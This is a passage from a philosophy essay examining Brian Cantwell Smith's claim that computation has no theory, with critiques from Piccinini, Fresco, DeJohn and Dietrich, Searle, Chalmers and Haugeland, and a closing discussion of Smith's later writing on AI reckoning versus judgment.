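Going by Rapaport's notes, Smith argues at length in the essay against only two construals, formal symbol manipulation and effective computability. He dismisses digital state machines, information processing, algorithms, functions and physical symbol systems without a comparable argument, leaving that to *The Age of Significance*. Readers of the essay alone must therefore take much of his case on trust. One can still construct objections to the other construals, partly from his other writings.

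The gaps between a digital machine's states let it correct small errors before they accumulate. A circuit may treat anything below 1 volt as low and anything above 4 volts as high. If a 5-volt signal drops to 4.6 volts on its way across a chip, the next component still treats it as high and sends out a fresh 5 volts. A digital machine can therefore run for billions of steps or copy a file exactly, whereas in an analog computer every small change in voltage changes the answer.

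The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls digital computation the most important notion of computation, and it is clearly important in practice. As a definition of computing, however, it leaves out analog computers, including the three-body machine that Smith imagined in 1984. It also leaves out Turing machines if "finitely many states" is read strictly. A Turing machine's head has finitely many states, but its tape has no limit, so the whole machine can be in infinitely many conditions. Having finitely many states limits what a machine can do. For example, a device with only 100 states and no other memory cannot reliably check whether every opening bracket has a closing partner when the brackets are nested more than 100 deep, because it loses count.

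A real laptop has limited memory, so it qualifies as a digital state machine. But eight gigabytes of memory can be in about 2 to the power of 64 billion states, and a table of all the transitions between them would not help anyone understand a spreadsheet.

The definition also includes devices that few people would call computers. A coin-operated turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and pushing through locks it again. A defender can consistently say that the turnstile does compute a little, but this makes computationalism less informative. If minds are digital state machines in the same sense as turnstiles, then whatever is special about minds must come from something else, such as how many states they have or how those states are organised.

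A complete description of a machine's digital states also does not settle what it computes. A simple example, again not Smith's, is a gate with two inputs and two voltage levels, whose output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Inputs | Output | High is 1, low is 0 | High is 0, low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
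| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes "and" under the first labelling, because its output is 1 only if both inputs are, and "or" under the second, because its output is 1 if at least one input is. Relabelling also changes what larger circuits compute. For example, a circuit that adds two binary numbers *x* and *y* and drops any final carry computes *x* + *y* + 1 if one swaps the labels on all its inputs and outputs. An engineer testing the circuit for faults has to know which labelling its designers intended.

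Piccinini answered the case of the three-voltage device by looking at what its output affects. That cannot decide between the two labellings here, because both divide the voltages in the same place and every later component will behave identically under either.

A mechanist could instead reply that the gate performs one operation on two kinds of digit, and that people add the descriptions "and" and "or" when they take the digits to stand for truth and falsehood. This reply seems right, and it allows the gate to compute whether or not its voltages mean anything. But then "and", "or" and "plus" no longer name what the hardware does on its own. Explaining a machine by saying that it adds still requires the relation between digits and numbers that Rescorla found missing from Turing's account.

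### Information processing

Many people with no theory of computing would probably say that computers process information. University courses teach this too. Loyola Marymount University's *Foundations of Computer Science*, for example, defines computation as "the processing of information". Whether this definition is any good depends on what "information" means, and the word has at least two relevant senses.

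In the mathematician Claude Shannon's statistical sense, the amount of information in a message depends on how improbable it is. A message with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. The result of a fair coin toss has a probability of ½, so it carries one bit, while one of eight equally likely messages carries three. Engineers use this measure to calculate how far they can compress a file or how fast they can send it.

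Measuring information in bits is exact, and it doesn't require a theory of meaning, because it ignores what messages are about. But it does not distinguish computing from storage or transmission, since a telephone cable carries bits without computing anything. It also fails to capture what people use computing for. If someone enters 17 × 23 into a working calculator, the output must be 391. Given the input, that output has a probability of 1, so it adds log₂ 1 = 0 bits, even though a person who didn't know the product has learned something.

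In the other sense, information is *about* something. The height of the mercury in a thermometer carries information about the temperature because the temperature causes it. Smith's tree rings also carry this kind of information, and they cannot be wrong about the tree's age. But a payroll program can record the wrong salary for somebody, and an engineer's program can calculate the load on a bridge that nobody will ever build. Neither that salary nor that bridge exists, so neither can have caused the machine's states.

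A theorist could widen the notion of information to include information that is false or about things that don't exist. This would cover the payroll program and the bridge, but information would then be much the same as representation, and the theorist would have to provide the account of intentionality that Smith's conceptual criterion requires. It would still be unclear what makes processing such information *computing*. Piccinini raises a version of this problem for Smith's own later description of computers as meaningful material systems, a description he thinks would include paintings and DVD players.

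The information processing construal probably owes some of its appeal to the double meaning of "information". Shannon's theory provides only the mathematics, and the everyday notion of being informed about something provides only the connection with minds.

### Algorithms, functions and physical symbol systems

The remaining construals share many of these problems. We can know which function a machine calculates without knowing how it gets from input to output. For example, a machine can multiply by looking up products in a stored table or by adding repeatedly. Some functions, such as the halting function, are also ones no Turing machine can calculate, and we have to bring back effective computability to exclude them.

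Describing computation in terms of algorithms restores the steps in between. But an algorithm is usually supposed to be a mechanical procedure, which again leads back to effective computability. Many algorithms also deal with numbers. For example, to say that a machine follows Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is again to take numerals as standing for numbers.

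The physical symbol systems construal looks better suited to Smith's purposes, because Newell and Simon insisted that computers handle symbols of every kind, not only numerals. Smith welcomes this in *Computational Reflections*, but he objects that they explained meaning as a relation to things inside the machine. He finds the same habit throughout computer science. A program that controls a lift might contain the name LIST-OF-FLOORS. A programmer takes the name to refer to the floors of a building, but under the standard theory it refers to a location in memory, because that is what the machine can reach. A compiler writer is right to consider the memory location, since the compiler has to produce instructions that find it. But if the list leaves out the fourth floor, the program is wrong even though the machine can reach the location, and the error can be explained only by referring to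 the building's actual floors.

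## Why Smith expects no theory of computation, and what follows for minds and machines

The lift program also depends on what its designers count as a floor. To extend Smith's example, the building might have a mezzanine, a staff-only basement and a roof terrace with its own button. The designers have to decide which of these are floors before anyone can say whether LIST-OF-FLOORS is complete. Smith argues near the end of the essay that a theory of computation needs an ontology, an account of what exists and of what makes something one object or one kind of thing.

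In a late draft of *Computational Reflections*, Smith gives the example of a university's course records. The computer stores each course as a bundle of identifiers for its number, department, instructor and so on. To check a rule about student-teacher ratios, a person has to know that each bundle represents a course, and may also have to know whether two bundles with different instructors represent the same course. Programmers constantly make such judgements, for instance about when two files count as the same file, and Smith thinks computer science mostly ignores how they do it.

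Smith had worked on this problem in *On the Origin of Objects*. *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux* (Toribio 1999) describes that book as an extended search for a non-circular account of intentionality and computation. In it, Smith holds that people divide the world into objects, or "register" it, in order to think about it and get things done, and that the world does not come already divided. A theorist who takes objects for granted therefore leaves out part of what a theory of meaning should explain.

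The essay also argues that the things Silicon Valley calls computers form no coherent class. Fresco (2008) reports Smith's argument that definitions of computers as universal, programmable or rule-following all appeal to higher-order properties, which a thing has by virtue of its other properties. Smith thinks these are the wrong sort of property to mark out computing. He compares computers to cars, which matter a great deal to people and to the economy but are not the subject of a lasting intellectual inquiry. Neither is a natural kind, a class like gold or electrons whose members share a nature that scientists can discover. Smith therefore concludes that computation is not a subject matter and that there will be no theory of it.

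Smith considers the lack of a theory of computation good news. In Rapaport's notes, computers are "intentional artifacts", things people have made that are about something. DeJohn and Dietrich quote Smith's view that the results of computer science are "practical, synthetic, raw material" for theories of causation, semantics and ontology, and his remark that "we, not the physicists" must develop a theory of everything. If computers have no special nature, they are physical things with meaning that people can build, take apart and alter, and what people learn about how they come to mean things might apply to any physical thing that has meaning, including a person. Those lessons might apply only to computers if computers had a special nature.

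### Does "no theory" follow?

The failure of seven accounts of computation is weak evidence that an eighth will fail, and Fresco calls Smith's prediction too hasty. Smith's list was also incomplete, since Piccinini set out his mechanistic account in 2007, five years after the essay.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about natural kinds. Fresco replies that people can usually tell what is a car and roughly how one works, but often cannot tell what computes, so computers need a theory and cars do not. This reply doesn't help much, because people would also be unsure what computes if computers had no common nature. Stufflebeam's approach in *What Makes Something A (Digital) Computer?* is better. He treats "computer" as the name of a nonnatural kind and still asks what makes something a computer. Economists similarly have theories of money, even though coins, shells and bank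 entries have no physical nature in common.

The history of the steam engine offers another comparison, though not one of Smith's. In 1824 the engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine could get out of heat. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature *T*₁ and gives it off at a lower temperature *T*₂ can turn at most the fraction

1 − *T*₂/*T*₁

of that heat into work. With a boiler at 450 kelvin and a condenser at 300, the limit is one third. Carnot's question helped to start thermodynamics, which applies to stars and living cells as well as engines. Smith hopes for something similar from computing, that people will study an artefact and learn about much else. But Carnot's limit is also a deep result about heat engines as such, and heat engines are no more a natural kind than cars are. An artefact can lead to a general theory and still have a theory of its own.

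DeJohn and Dietrich object to the appeal to natural kinds. They say Smith assumes that the world comes already sorted into atoms, ducks and galaxies, and that his radical conclusion loses its support without that assumption. This misdescribes Smith, who had written a whole book denying it. Their objection nevertheless exposes a tension in his position. If people's practices sort the world into atoms and ducks, it is no special defect of computers that they are sorted the same way. Smith could plausibly answer that some categories support deep theories and others don't, but then the only way to find out whether "computer" does would be to keep trying to build the theory.

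By the end of his life Smith seems to have been less pessimistic. In the draft of *Computational Reflections* he still declines to treat computing as a basic category, because he finds it unclear what it means to compute something. But he says that if computers are a special type of meaningful mechanism, computer scientists should explain what is special about them. If "computing" is only a name for what all active meaningful mechanisms do, he thinks they should offer a theory of all such mechanisms. A better theory, in his view, would cover both what happens inside a machine and what its states refer to, and allow each to depend on the other. Users would have to supply some of the references, as a logician does in saying what the symbols of a formal language stand for. These requirements for a theory of computation are hard to reconcile with his prediction that there will never be one.

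### What is left of computationalism

In a footnote to the draft, Smith says it is trivial that people are meaningful mechanisms, since by "mechanism" he means only something physically embodied, and anyone who doesn't believe in a separate mental substance will agree. He contrasts this with the thesis that people are computers, which people regard as substantive. But Piccinini reports on The Brains Blog that, in the introduction to *The Age of Significance*, Smith holds that there is nothing more to say about computers than that they are meaningful material systems.

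These remarks leave computationalism with very little content. If computers are only physical things with meaning, "the mind is a computer" adds little to "the mind is physical and has meaning". This conclusion is an inference from Smith's premises. Older disputes about the mind would remain, such as whether thought proceeds in discrete steps or uses symbols with a grammar, and people could answer these questions without deciding what a computer is.

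Piccinini objects that Smith's description also covers pictures and DVD players, though he suspects Smith will not mind, since Smith thinks no account of computation is possible. The word "active" in the later draft would exclude a painting but not a DVD player, which turns marks on a disc into images of a car chase. The description would therefore fail as a definition of "computer", but Smith can reply that he isn't offering one. That reply leaves computationalists with a problem, because the claim that the mind resembles a DVD player in being physical and having meaning is true but explains nothing.

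Fresco draws a stronger conclusion. If the mind is a computer, and nobody will ever have an adequate theory of computers, then computationalists will never have an adequate computational theory of the mind. He offers this as a reason to resist Smith. In the argument as it stands, he overlooks the difference between a theory of everything that computes and a theory of one thing that does. An engineer can explain in full how a particular chess program chooses its moves without a general theory of computers, and psychologists might similarly explain how people recognise faces. But without such a theory, they could not say why their explanation counts as *computational*. That is a serious loss for computationalism as a philosophical thesis, and Smith's own cognitive criterion implies as much, since a theory of computation must make the thesis intelligible to meet it.

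DeJohn and Dietrich think Smith demands more of computationalism than its supporters ever promised, and accuse him of moving the goalposts "clear out to the parking lot". They define computationalism as the hypothesis that cognition is best explained as the execution of algorithms for Turing-computable functions, meaning those a Turing machine can calculate. On this view, a psychologist explains an ability by breaking one large function into smaller ones and showing how they interact. The hypothesis leaves open which functions these are, what representations they use and whether the brain is built anything like a desktop computer. DeJohn and Dietrich therefore regard it as a framework for research rather than a theory of mind.

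They add that the hypothesis is still substantive enough to be false, and describe two discoveries that would refute it. The first is a cognitive system that executes a function no Turing machine can compute. But in the same review they argue, against the philosopher Jack Copeland, that nobody could ever recognise such a system, because the results of every test would also fit a large Turing machine. The second is a cognitive system that quickly solves arbitrarily large cases of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. A brain that did this would upset current beliefs about which problems are hard, but its functions would still be Turing-computable, because a Turing machine can solve the problem given enough time.

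So the restriction to Turing-computable functions gives the hypothesis less content than DeJohn and Dietrich suppose. More of its content comes from their statement that the explanations involve computations "performed over representations". This distinguishes a mind from a planet, whose orbit people can also calculate, but it relies on the notion of representation, which Smith wanted explained. DeJohn and Dietrich are right that psychologists can use representations without a finished theory of them, as chemists used atoms before anyone knew what atoms were made of. But a philosopher who says that computation explains how a physical thing can have thoughts about the world claims more, and Smith can fairly ask that philosopher to explain representation.

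### Programs, minds and the Chinese Room

Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is the best-known argument against the larger promise. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook, and people outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person matches the characters by shape, copies out others as the rules direct and passes back answers that a Chinese speaker might have given, but understands none of it. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing the person lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. The underlying argument is that programs are purely syntactic, minds have meanings, and syntax is not sufficient for meaning.

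The claim that programs are purely syntactic restates the formal symbol manipulation construal, which Smith rejects partly because real computers act on the things their symbols are about. In the draft of *Computational Reflections* he goes further and says that describing a machine's uninterpreted states is no more an account of computing than describing ink spots is an account of written language. By the same reasoning, Searle's story of someone matching shapes leaves out whatever makes the process a computation. This application to Searle is an inference, but it follows the pattern of what Smith says about Fodor in the essay. If computers are not formal symbol manipulators, proving that formal symbol manipulators cannot understand Chinese does not prove that computers cannot.

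Searle could give up the premise that computing is purely syntactic and keep his conclusion. He had already considered putting the room inside a robot, with cameras that send signals in and motors that carry out the replies. The person in the room still only receives more characters to match. Searle also distinguishes meaning that a thing has by itself from meaning that people give it, as they do with the words in a book. Smith leaves room for this distinction, since he says that a computer's states can represent other things, or at least that people can take them to. If all the meaning in computers comes from people, computing is not purely syntactic, but the computer still understands nothing.

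Smith's position is also a problem for anyone who hopes that writing the right program would be enough to make a mind. In the draft he imagines a computer that uses the label "MSU" for both Michigan State and Montana State, and so reports that two students attend the same university when they don't. Suppose instead that each university runs its own copy of the same admissions program, and each copy stores "MSU" as the name of the home institution. The code is the same and the machines may go through the same steps, but one has records about Michigan State and the other about Montana State. What the records are about depends on where the machine is and who uses it. If thoughts are like this, no program is enough by itself to produce a thought about Michigan State. A machine might still have such a thought if it also had the right connections to Michigan State.

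The philosopher David Chalmers rejects Searle's conclusion without making meaning part of computation. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, he argues that a computation specifies a pattern of causal organisation, meaning which states cause which others. A physical system implements the computation if its parts have that pattern, including how they *would* have behaved given other inputs. Chalmers then argues that mentality is an "organizational invariant", a property that survives any replacement of parts that preserves the pattern. Digestion is not an organizational invariant, because a model of the stomach with the same organisation but different chemicals digests no food. Chalmers asks his readers to imagine a person's neurons being replaced one at a time by chips that respond in the same way, and he finds it implausible that the person's experience would fade during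 the replacement. If he is right, any system with the right causal organisation has a mind, and theorists of mind need nothing more from the notion of computation.

He has also parodied Searle's argument by arguing that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The mistake is to confuse the recipe with the baking. A program is likewise a text, but running it on a machine is a physical process with causes and effects.

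Smith could say that Chalmers is describing causation rather than computing, since that is what Smith thinks computability theory is about. But Chalmers could give up the word "computation" and keep his thesis about minds. Their substantive disagreement is about the two admissions offices, whose machines have the same internal causal organisation but keep records about different things. Chalmers can restrict his thesis to the mental properties that depend on what happens inside a system, which may be enough for conscious experience. But internal organisation is not enough for the ability to think about one university and not another, and Smith has the better case on that point.

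John Haugeland sets a different condition in *Authentic Intentionality*, his contribution to Scheutz's collection. He argues that genuine intentionality requires the capacity for objective knowledge, meaning beliefs that are true, and not by accident. His model is science, in which researchers have to ask whether they carried out an experiment properly, then whether it was the right experiment, and, if all else fails, whether to abandon the theory behind it. Someone has to take responsibility for asking these questions. Haugeland holds that animals and robots take no such responsibility, and so have only an imitation of intentionality.

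Haugeland's argument is weakest where it moves from science to knowledge in general. He thinks a similar case would hold for common sense, though he admits it would be less clear. A jay that returns to where it buried an acorn is right about the place, and not by luck, but it has never questioned its methods. Haugeland would have to say that the jay's memory is not really about the acorn, which is hard to believe. His condition is more convincing as an account of what it takes to be answerable for a belief, and a machine could get many things right without meeting it.

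### Smith's later books

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith distinguished reckoning, the calculation at which AI systems excel, from judgment, which he described as deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. He thought no existing approach to AI would produce judgment, and he feared that people would rely on reckoning where they needed judgment.

This is the part of Smith's work that people mostly read now. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who knew him for over thirty years, spoke at a 2026 symposium in his honour and published her talk as *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. She counts AI's gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex code and fluent conversation as reckoning, and thinks he is still right about judgment. She also applies his ontology to language models, arguing that people had to learn to find objects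 in the world, whereas the models get a world already sorted into objects from text people have written. She thinks the models have no self for which anything is at stake.

Her reading makes Smith's claim hard to test. If a proof, a working program and a good conversation all count as reckoning, it is not clear what a machine could do that would count as judgment. Smith answered that the difference between right and wrong has to matter *to* the machine. There is no agreed way to establish that from a machine's behaviour, so AI's growing abilities neither support nor refute his claim.

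Smith never finished the larger project, *The Age of Significance*. In 1996 he listed it as forthcoming. By 2010 he was planning seven volumes, with a chapter to appear online each month and MIT Press to print the books, but a year later only the introduction was out.

Smith's *Computational Reflections* appeared in May 2026. In an endorsement, the computer scientist Terry Winograd connects the book with generative AI, which he says produces coherent hallucinations from tokens and does not represent lived meaning. Meng, Namazov and colleagues (2026) apply Smith's concerns to software design in *Making Software Meaningful*. They cite his complaint that there are no real theories of what makes a symbol be about something, and suggest that the new book was meant to fill the gap. They propose that everyone who works on a piece of software should agree on a list of the individuals, actions and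 facts it deals with. When Alice registers, for example, the action creates a user and adds the fact that this user's name is "alice". Such a list would help designers and programmers find out where they disagree. It does not explain what makes a symbol be about something, since people who agree that a record stands for Alice already know how to take one thing as standing for another.
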